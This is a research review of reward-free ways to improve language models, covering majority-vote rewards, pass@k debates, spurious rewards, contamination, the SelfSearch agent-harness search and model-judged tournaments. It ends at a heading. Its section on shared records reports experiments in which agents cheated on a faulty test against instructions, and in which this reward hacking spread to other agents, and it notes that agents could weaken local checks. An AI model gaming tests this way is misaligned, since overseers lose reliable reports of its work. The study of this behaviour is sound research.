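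where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a standard theorem. Sampling adds randomness, but *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that randomness generated inside the loop carries no information about X. External data or a check against true answers would break the assumption.

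The premise that the search uses only the model and the prompt is roughly true of reward-free methods, but the prompts can contain a lot of help. Wang and colleagues' model writes its own questions, but TTRL trains on questions people wrote, which show the model which topics matter. A multiple-choice question even lists the right answer among a few others. A more serious problem with the argument is its use of the word "information".

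### What computation can add

The inequality is correct, but it implies very little about mathematics. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, note that a problem X with a unique answer Y satisfies

H(Y | X) = 0,

where H is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The question already contains all the information about its answer, so there is none left to add.

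The rules of arithmetic fix the product of 4,729 and 8,316, but a model that has to give it immediately may well get it wrong. It can instead write down 4,729 × 8,000 = 37,832,000, 4,729 × 300 = 1,418,700 and 4,729 × 16 = 75,664, then add them to get 39,326,364. The model now has an answer that it could not give immediately, even though it received no outside information. Similarly, the rules of chess fix the best result that each side can force from any position, but a player has to work through many lines of play to find a move they would miss at a glance.

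Mutual information ignores this difference because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with a fixed computing budget can learn from some data. Unlike mutual information, epiplexity can increase through computation alone.

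They demonstrate this with cellular automata, rows of binary cells that change according to a simple rule. They applied each rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the result. The models quickly learned to predict the first rule's results, could not predict the second's, and kept slowly learning structure from the third's. Generating the data took the same amount of computation under each rule, so computation can create noise as well as something worth learning, and a search still needs a signal that distinguishes the two.

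AlphaZero, the best-known example from Finzi and colleagues, had such a signal. It reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without human games. The rules determine who has won each game, so they are a verifier in the sense used here. AlphaZero shows that computation can produce new skill without human data, but not that a self-generated signal is enough.

In the multiplication example, a vote could provide the signal, as long as the model's slips lead to different wrong products.

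The sceptical conclusion therefore holds only if everything a model could work out counts as something it "already has". By that standard, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic already has every theorem that follows from them. Even a strongly sceptical paper, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), accepts that more computation can improve access to information without increasing the total amount of it.

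### Questions that computation cannot settle

This reply works only when the prompt and the model's knowledge together determine the answer. They do not determine who won an election held after the model's training ended, or the boiling point of a compound that nobody has measured. Reasoning can rule out some answers and make others more likely, but settling such questions requires an observation.

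The same is true of people's wishes. A model can have learned that most readers like short emails without having learned whether a particular reader does. In the earlier test of ICM, the hidden preference for poems that mention the sun was an individual preference of this kind. An instruction-tuned model has learned a lot about what people generally like, and a search can apply that knowledge to new cases, but it cannot discover where a particular person differs. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for matters of taste, where labelled answers are also hardest to obtain.

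### The pass@k dispute

When computation can settle a question, experiments are needed to show whether a search finds anything new in practice. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models with external rewards based on known answers or program tests. This is a useful comparison because if training on true answers only brings out abilities a model already has, training on its guesses at those answers is unlikely to do more.

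*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. To estimate which problems a model can solve at all, the researchers gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct (pass@k with a large k). The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

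For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, but this did not close the gap. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions, which brought in something from outside the base model, raised pass@k at every k.

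Later results partly support this. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RLVR raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model, using greedy decoding, got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts.

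Other results show that reward-based training can widen the range of problems a model can solve under some conditions. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains at pass@128 when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. The paper argues that Yue and colleagues saw no such gains because pretraining covers standard mathematics and programming well. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, for agents that use tools, the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts. Training mostly improved how the agents used the information they retrieved. Retrieval adds new text during a task, so the result may not apply to a search that relies on the model alone.

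Problems that the model never solves are the hardest case. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a family of training methods makes no progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answers. GRPO, for example, gets no learning signal from a problem when every sample receives the same reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds a little help from a teacher on selected problems, so that some samples succeed and training can reinforce them. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RLVR.

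On problems the model never solves, majority voting is worse than training on true answers. One answer usually still gets the most votes, so majority voting gives rewards, but only to wrong answers.

Under pass@k, a "new" ability can only mean one that was out of reach within a stated number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They chose values of k up to about a thousand, which are large but practical.

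### Does TTRL go beyond the base model?

He and colleagues conclude that TTRL, which uses self-generated rewards, lets a model solve a broader range of problems. They cite the result, described earlier, that a single response after TTRL beats the base model's vote among 1,024 samples. More votes would not have closed the gap, because voting had almost levelled off, with the 7-billion-parameter model gaining less than two points between 32 samples and 1,024.

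The comparison does not support that conclusion. A vote identifies only the most common answer, so it can miss a correct answer that the model also produces. A correct answer with 20% of the samples loses a large vote to a wrong one with 30%, but it still appears in nearly every batch of 16. Training that made the correct answer the most common would beat the vote without solving anything the base model could not. The right comparison is with the base model's pass@k, which the appendix does not give for these runs.

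The result also comes from only two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small set of competition problems. Work on random rewards gives particular reason to distrust gains in this model family.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote the MATH-500 gains, in percentage points, from the paper's first version.

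| Reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct format, whatever the answer | 16.4 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.6 |
| Majority vote | 26.5 |
| True answer | 28.8 |

A random reward produced about four-fifths of the gain from majority voting, so the vote can account for only the remaining five points. Rewarding wrong answers came within two points of the full majority-voting gain. The gain is therefore weaker evidence that agreement identifies correct answers than it would seem without these comparisons.

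Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards would be expected to cancel out, since they push the model towards good and bad responses equally. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 50% has bounds of 40% and 60%. A token that starts at 85% has a lower bound of 68%, but its upper bound is 102%, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits how far the second token's probability can fall but not how far it can rise, so common tokens tend to become more common, which is another form of sharpening.

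In Qwen2.5-Math, one of the strengthened habits was writing solutions in the style of computer code without running it. The share of such solutions rose from 65% to over 90%, and they tend to be more accurate for this model. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from random rewards. The effect also depends on the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random and similar rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle.

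Mao and colleagues report that *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect to the model's initial accuracy rather than clipping, because a model that is usually right has fewer wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce.

### Contaminated benchmarks

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer the less favourable explanation that Qwen2.5 models had seen the test questions during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark newer than the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the rest of any question.

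The model also completed 42% of the AMC questions and 20% of the AIME 2024 questions. Since He and colleagues' comparison used one of these two benchmarks, TTRL may partly have made the model better at recalling memorised answers.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained on them. True rewards, based on how close an answer was to the correct one, steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. With true rewards, the model eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. This suggests that training extended its abilities somewhat, although 16 attempts are much easier to beat than the 128 or more that Yue and colleagues used.

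*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Training with incorrect rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B but not of Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B, and the paper traces the gain to memorised answers.

But contamination cannot be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B on newly generated word problems, starting from versions of the model saved at different points in its original training. One version came from early in the second stage, when the data had shifted towards selected, task-focused material. Random rewards raised its accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. The result was fragile, since average changes for other versions from the same stage were as low as −11.8 points.

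In another experiment, they replaced the questions themselves with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never passed 23%. The random tokens contained no problems to learn from, so training must have helped the model make better use of abilities it already had. Mao and colleagues warn that the model may simply have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

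### A control for self-generated signals

These findings imply that any self-generated reward should have to beat a random reward under the same training procedure, on questions that the model cannot have memorised, and in several model families. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends including such rewards as a control and testing different families. The comparison should use averages over many runs, because Mao and colleagues' results show that a single lucky run with random rewards can look like a breakthrough.

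The model's score before training also has to be measured correctly. Chandak and colleagues examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, three of which used the model's confidence as the reward. Most of the papers reported a score for the untrained model that was well below the figure from its developer or from standardised tests. Several trained models scored lower than their own untrained versions did when those were measured properly.

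TTRL passes part of this test. Its gain of 15 points on MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more convincing than its larger gains with Qwen2.5-Math. Wu and colleagues found that random rewards barely improved that Llama model's score on the same benchmark, or lowered it, and that its base version showed little sign of having memorised the questions. Agreement therefore seems to carry information about correctness. This comparison combines two experiments with different set-ups, though, and a direct comparison on new questions would be stronger evidence.

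### Real gains that are not new

A model can become more useful without learning anything new, most simply by presenting its answers properly. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without that format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* similarly attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting, though longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning. Better formatting still helps someone who needs a readable answer, but a better prompt might have achieved the same without training.

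Training with true answers as the reward can also turn a correct method that appears in only 5% of solutions into the usual one. A vote can do this only if the errors of the more common methods are so scattered that the rare method's answer still gets the most votes. Even with external rewards, higher scores do not always mean better methods. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) found that the gains from training models on two combinatorial problems often came from superficial shortcuts.

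Making fewer slips can greatly increase the length of the problems a model can solve. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 99% of the time. It completes 37% of 100-step problems, but only about 1 in 23,000 problems with 1,000 steps. If its slips lead to different wrong answers, a vote can identify the right answers to the shorter problems, and training on them might raise the reliability of each step to 99.9%. The model would then complete 37% of the 1,000-step problems, and its pass@256 on them would rise from about 1% to almost 100%.

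This counts as discovery under the pass@k test, although the model has only become more careful and hasn't learned a new method. A reward-free search could in principle extend the range of problems a model can solve in this way, moving from short problems to longer ones. Each stage depends on the vote being right, because a consistent error in the short problems would carry over into every longer one.

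## Improving agents without scoring them

The searches described so far look for better answers. A search can also look for a better agent, meaning a language model together with the instructions, tools and code that let it act on a computer. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the software around it, called the harness. One improvement, such as a more reliable file editor, can then help with later tasks.

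Most searches for better agents rely on scores. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has it rewrite its own code, evaluates the new agent and adds it to the archive. SelfSearch, by Yang and colleagues, starts from an adapted version of that system's coding agent but removes the evaluation.

### How SelfSearch works

The starting agent can run shell commands and can view, create or replace whole files. The same agent solves ordinary tasks and edits its own code, so a better tool can also improve later edits. The search runs as follows:

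1. The starting agent edits a copy of itself twice, under two different directions. The "capability" direction asks for tools that overcome a limitation. The "adaptive" direction asks for better ways to change course when a plan fails. The search keeps the records of these edits but discards the edited copies, so two lineages begin from the same agent.
2. In each generation, the current agent of each lineage reads the latest record from both lineages. A record contains the editing agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and the code it changed.
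3. The agent looks for a limitation in the records, edits a copy of its own code to address it, and checks the edit.
4. The edited copy becomes the next agent in that lineage, whether or not it is better.
5. The search stops after ten generations. Only then do the researchers run benchmarks, on the last agent of each lineage.

The agents work without network access. A program that they cannot edit sets the spending limits and stores the records.

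Yang and colleagues ran one search with each of two model families. In each search, a stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol or DeepSeek V4 Pro) did the editing, and a cheaper one from the same family (GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek V4 Flash) was tested on the benchmarks. The cheaper model therefore benefits from the stronger model's knowledge of software engineering, so this is not pure self-improvement.

### Results

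The benchmarks were 120 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks in eight programming languages from SWE-bench Multilingual, and all 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Family and benchmark | Starting agent | Capability lineage | Adaptive lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Verified | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| GPT, Multilingual | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
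| GPT, Terminal-Bench | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek, Verified | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek, Multilingual | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek, Terminal-Bench | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

The average score of the two final agents was higher than the starting agent's in all six rows, by about 1 to 7 points. Of the twelve individual results, ten were better, one was unchanged and one was worse. The worse result came from the DeepSeek capability agent, which solved 40 of the Multilingual tasks, one fewer than the starting agent, but cut the average cost per task from 5.2 to 3.2 cents.

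The changes also worked with other models. When DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the two agents from the GPT search, it solved 83.3% and 85.0% of the Verified tasks, up from 81.7% with the starting agent. GPT-5.6 Luna likewise did slightly better with the agents from the DeepSeek search.

### How much could be luck

The largest gain, on Terminal-Bench with the GPT family, is ten tasks, from 39 to 49. Both agents solved 33 of the tasks, so the new agent solved 16 that the old one had failed and failed 6 that the old one had solved. For b tasks gained and c lost out of n, the standard error of the change is

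√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which here is 5.1 percentage points. The gain of 11.2 points therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 21 points. If the agents were equally good, each of the 22 tasks would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. That is borderline evidence, and this is the best of twelve results.

Combining the results from all 269 tasks gives a more reliable answer. The last column shows how often two equally good agents would differ by at least the observed amount.

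| Final agent | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Chance if equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, capability | 28 | 11 | about 1% |
| GPT, adaptive | 18 | 14 | about 60% |
| DeepSeek, capability | 25 | 13 | about 7% |
| DeepSeek, adaptive | 26 | 11 | about 2% |

Luck on the benchmarks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, both lineages in a family share one baseline run, so if the starting agent had an unlucky run, both would seem to improve more than they did.

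Scores from such runs vary a good deal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, ran each agent eight times on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The standard deviation between an agent's runs was 1.7 to 4.8 points. On SWE-bench Verified, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a 2-point gain on that benchmark takes about nine runs.

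Measuring how reliably SelfSearch produces good agents would require repeating the search. More benchmark runs would only show how good these four agents are. The two lineages do not count as repeats because they read each other's records and copy each other's tools.

Suppose the true gain varies between searches with standard deviation s, and the measured gain varies between benchmark runs with standard deviation e. With M searches and R benchmark runs for each, the variance of the average gain is

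s²/M + e²/(M × R).

If s were 3 points and e were 5, one search with one run would give a standard error of 5.8 points. Ten runs of the same agent would lower it only to 3.4, while ten searches with one run each would lower it to 1.8. At the reported prices, ten searches and one run of each final agent on all three benchmarks would cost about $140 to $170 per model family.

Other work suggests that s could be small. *RRSI* (2026) ran each of its agent searches twice. Both runs improved on the starting agent in every setting, and in one setting their average scores on unfamiliar tasks were 43.6 and 43.7. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) ran each search three times and found standard deviations below one point. But those searches evaluate candidates as they go, which helps remove bad changes. SelfSearch keeps every successor, so its s could still be large.

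Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found that agents that learn by writing notes after each task were much less stable. Adding the notes increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. The agents' performance also depended on the order of the tasks. One method raised the average score on a web-browsing benchmark by 1.5 points when the easier tasks came first, but lowered it by 4.5 points when the order was random.

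The uncertainty matters most for the tests of why SelfSearch works. Yang and colleagues ran one version without the records and another in which the starting agent made every edit. The table gives the average percentage of Verified tasks solved by the two final agents.

| Version | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| No records | 74.2 | 83.8 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 74.6 | 83.8 |
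| Full SelfSearch | 76.2 | 86.7 |

The full version did best in both families, which fits the idea that both the records and the improving editor help. But its lead was only four to seven successes out of 240 attempts, and each version had only one search. In the DeepSeek family, the model achieved about two-fifths of the full gain without any records.

### Comparison with searches that use scores

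Yang and colleagues built two evaluation-guided searches for comparison. Each made ten revisions and ran every new agent on ten tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The editing agent could read the results, including the official tests. Linear search always revised the latest agent, while archive search could return to earlier ones. The researchers then tested the highest-scoring revision on the remaining 110 Verified tasks and the Multilingual ones. The table gives the percentage solved on each and the cost of the search.

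| Family and measure | SelfSearch, capability | SelfSearch, adaptive | Archive search | Linear search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Verified | 78.2 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| GPT, Multilingual | 60.0 | 58.3 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT, search cost | $6.52 for both agents | (same search) | $7.53 | $12.35 |
| DeepSeek, Verified | 87.3 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek, Multilingual | 66.7 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
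| DeepSeek, search cost | $4.03 for both agents | (same search) | $7.90 | $8.59 |

SelfSearch was cheaper in both families, and its results were about as good. It beat the best competitor on the Verified tasks by a single task in each family, so the comparison does not show that it finds better agents.

The scored searches also had little data to guide them. If an agent solves 75% of tasks in general, its score on a set of ten has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the highest-scoring revision may have been lucky. A larger set would guide the search better but require more runs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the budgets.

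Evaluation-guided search does not guarantee steady progress either. Wang and colleagues tested four such methods on two harnesses and two benchmarks. Averaged over eight runs, 11 of the 16 resulting agents improved, by at most 6.6 points. All 16 lost some tasks that their starting agents had solved at least once.

A clear advantage of SelfSearch is that it never sees the benchmark tasks, so it cannot tune an agent to them. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) notes that recent studies often use overlapping tasks for the search and the final test, which can exaggerate the gain.

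In SelfSearch's best-known result, its DeepSeek capability agent, given more reasoning and looser limits, solved 82.0% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and tied with OpenAI's Codex for the top score among the harnesses in a public comparison. This is weaker evidence for the search itself, because the starting agent was not run under those settings and the search's contribution is therefore unknown.

### What takes the place of a score

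SelfSearch doesn't use a score, but it gets plenty of evidence from outside the model. The computer returns an error when an agent calls a tool wrongly, and a local check can fail when an edit breaks the code. The argument that a closed loop cannot gain information therefore does not apply to SelfSearch.

For example, in generation 5 of the DeepSeek search, the adaptive agent shortened long search results by keeping only the beginning and end of each line, which could hide matching text in the middle. In generation 6, the capability agent read the record from generation 5 and centred the excerpts on the match. In generation 7, the adaptive agent reproduced the fault, copied the repair and confirmed that the matching text was visible.

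This evidence can show that a tool works, but not that it is useful for other tasks. The GPT agents spent several generations building and refining a tool for reading their own records, but never used it on the benchmarks. By contrast, the final agents in both families used exact-text replacement, which changes a passage without rewriting the whole file, on 71% to 79% of the benchmark tasks.

SelfSearch therefore relies on an overlap between editing an agent and doing the tasks users care about. The overlap is large for programming, since editing an agent and programming both involve reading code, changing it and checking the result. It would be much smaller for an agent that negotiates contracts or teaches children.

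The editing model's knowledge from training also takes the place of a score. Yang and colleagues note that the new tools resemble designs known to help coding agents, so the model's training may have helped it identify what the bare starting agent lacked. People also contributed guidance through prompts. The DeepSeek prompt, for example, advised against requiring extra planning and repeated passes without evidence that they were worthwhile.

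### Tournaments judged by the model

For open-ended work such as proposing scientific hypotheses, a computer cannot check whether an idea has failed, but a search can have the model compare the candidates instead. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a Google system that does this with several agents based on Gemini 2.0. One agent proposes hypotheses, another reviews them using web searches, and a third runs a tournament that compares them in pairs, with a simulated debate for the leading ones. Another agent writes new hypotheses based on the winners, and these also enter the tournament.

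The system ranks hypotheses by Elo rating, a method from chess. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating A is expected to beat one with rating B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another is expected to win 76% of their comparisons. Ratings rose with computing time across 203 research goals. But a rating only measures how well a hypothesis does with this judge, so revisions that suit the judge's biases can raise ratings without making the hypotheses more accurate, as can also happen in self-refinement.

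Gottweis and colleagues first checked the ratings on GPQA's science questions, which have known answers. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right on 78.4% of questions. They compared this accuracy with the average for Gemini's own answers but not with a majority vote, so we don't know whether the tournament is more accurate than simple voting.

The system's reviews did worse on a task closer to real research, rediscovering hypotheses from recent biology papers. Their scores separated correct from incorrect ideas with an AUROC of 0.521, where 0.5 is chance. Feedback drawn from earlier reviews raised the AUROC to 0.597.

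Experts also ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three language models on 11 research goals. It came first overall with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34.

Laboratory tests supported the ideas more than the ranking. Oncologists chose five drugs from 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating a form of leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. Experts also picked three suggestions that were more novel, and one of these inhibited the cells. Nobody tested low-ranked suggestions, so the successes could be due to the model's general knowledge or the oncologists' choice rather than the ranking. In a separate test, the top-ranked hypothesis about how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria matched an unpublished discovery. This supports the ranking more directly, but it is a single case.

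Larger checks of model judges give mixed results. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 25,139 sets of expert ratings of hypotheses based on the experts' own papers. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the experts' on any measure. When the models compared pairs, they agreed with the experts in 53% to 61% of cases, and rewording the question could change their preferences. They also rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the experts' own, which may involve the self-preference described earlier.

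Newer judges agree more closely with experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 research ideas correlated at 0.59 with those of three experts, about as well as the experts' scores correlated with one another (0.57). The exception was soundness, on which the experts also agreed least. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that a model judge agreed with individual experts more often (68%) than the experts agreed with each other (58%), though on only ten pairs of reports. *Before the Action* (2026) reports close agreement between expert and model rankings overall, but much less in biomedicine, Co-Scientist's main field.

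Even perfect agreement with experts would not show that the winning ideas work. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas written by experts or by a language model. Once the work was done, reviewers' scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas, which erased the model's earlier lead. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that the leading models of the time did no better than chance at predicting which of two AI research ideas would succeed more in experiments.

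Results from experiments can improve these predictions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), knowledge from earlier experiments helped models rank untried changes and raised the best gain in a series of automated experiments by 15.8%. A tournament without experiments lacks this kind of knowledge.

### Bad habits in shared records

Shared records can spread mistakes as well as useful tools. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, agents that could only use a web browser wrote notes recommending APIs they had no access to, and later agents read this advice. The program that wrote the notes knew whether each task had succeeded, so access to a true reward did not prevent these mistakes.

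Deliberate rule-breaking can also spread among agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and told them not to write code specifically to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7% broke this rule. The rate was 94% when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 4% when the record contained only honest work.

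Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Most of these experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which also ran SelfSearch's GPT agents on the benchmarks. Every OpenAI model tested was more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

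SelfSearch gives agents less reason to cheat because they have no benchmark to pass. An agent could still weaken a local check so that its edit appears to work, and agents in both lineages would read the record of this in the next generation. Since the search keeps every successor, nothing would automatically remove the habit. Evaluation-guided search could remove it with a good hidden test, but a faulty visible test would count the cheat as a success and make it more likely to be copied.

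It is less clear how far a habit would carry over between generations. Within one conversation, 70% of Vaid's agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. SelfSearch also starts each generation with a fresh agent, but gives it the full record of actions and code, which is closer to the shared records with which cheating spread most.

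Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. Noting in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid did not test deleting the cheat from the record. In SelfSearch, that would also delete the evidence that later agents learn from.

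## What is lost and gained compared with an external reward

Removing a bad habit from an agent's records requires someone to know that the habit is bad. An external reward supplies that kind of knowledge from outside the model, including which answers are right, what people want, and a measure the developer can use to decide when to stop optimising. Self-generated signals can replace knowledge of the right answers fairly well on familiar questions, but they can only partly replace knowledge of what people want. They are worst at replacing the measure of when to stop.

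### Facts about right answers

A model's own signals can replace an answer key for a while. Majority-vote rewards matched true rewards early in He and colleagues' main experiment, and Rentschler and Roberts found the same for a model's verdicts on its own arithmetic. Rentschler and Roberts ran six trials and changed only the reward, so differences in the training procedure cannot explain the match.

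Scores can also rise early when the signal carries little information about correctness. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems with three confidence rewards. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in 20 updates, then fell to 45.4% by update 80. They also counted the right answers that the model had not put in the required format.

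| Updates | Right answers in the required format | Right answers in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

After 20 updates the model solved no more problems than before. It had only learned to present its answers properly, and after that it got worse. (The paper prints 235 as the last total, apparently because it swaps the numbers of right and wrong answers.)

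The instruction-tuned version, which already followed the format better, fell from 63.6% to 49.6% over 80 updates. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, rose from 53.2% to 67.0% with the same reward. The abstract of *No Free Lunch* reports that confidence rewards match or beat true ones, but its result tables include no run with true rewards. The comparisons by He and colleagues and by Rentschler and Roberts are better evidence on that point.

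An external reward is not necessarily better. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct write 100 responses to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, then compared ways of choosing one response. The figures are average percentages of correct choices.

| Way of choosing | Accuracy |
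|---|---|
| First response | 68.4 |
| Self-verification | 68.2 |
| Majority vote | 72.2 |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1 |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7 |
| Perfect selection | 91.9 |

(The paper prints 66.9% for self-verification, but its four scores average 68.2%.)

The best-ranked reward model beat the vote by half a point on average but lost to it on MATH500, 78.2% to 83.0%. It also has to process every response, while counting votes takes almost no compute. Perfect selection would have scored almost 20 points higher than the vote. The large gain therefore depends on a reliable reward, which an off-the-shelf reward model may not provide.

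### What people want

Questions of taste often have no correct answer that a vote could identify. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* notes that checkable rewards also do not extend easily to ambiguous or subjective tasks. Information about people's tastes usually comes from human feedback.

People can instead state some of their preferences in the prompt. Rentschler and Roberts added a question about brevity to the judge's question about correctness, and weighted the two to control the accuracy and length of the answers. A person wrote the questions and set the weights, but nobody had to score any answers. This method requires people to state their preferences in advance, so it does not help when they recognise a good answer only on seeing it, which is when comparing finished outputs is most useful.

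A model trained on preferences may still express them poorly through its probabilities. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares two ways of reading a reward from the same language model. An explicit reward model adds a small component that converts the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. An implicit one uses

β × log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)),

where p₀ is the model before training on preferences. Both kinds learned from the same comparisons between answers, which GPT-4 had labelled, so neither is reward-free, but the experiment isolates the effect of using probabilities as the score.

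Across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit version usually ranked answers less accurately than the explicit one after paraphrasing or translation. It did about as well or better when the subject changed from general requests to mathematics or code. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to training that raises the probability of particular words. As a result, raising one sentence's score can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or lower it, even though the model's internal representations of the two sentences are often similar.

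Sensitivity to wording explains the implicit reward model's poorer performance better than the need to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The paper tests the second explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, yet it could not write a single valid route. The sensitivity to wording is a reason for caution about likelihood as a measure of quality, since two equally useful answers can have very different probabilities.

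### Over-optimisation of a reward model

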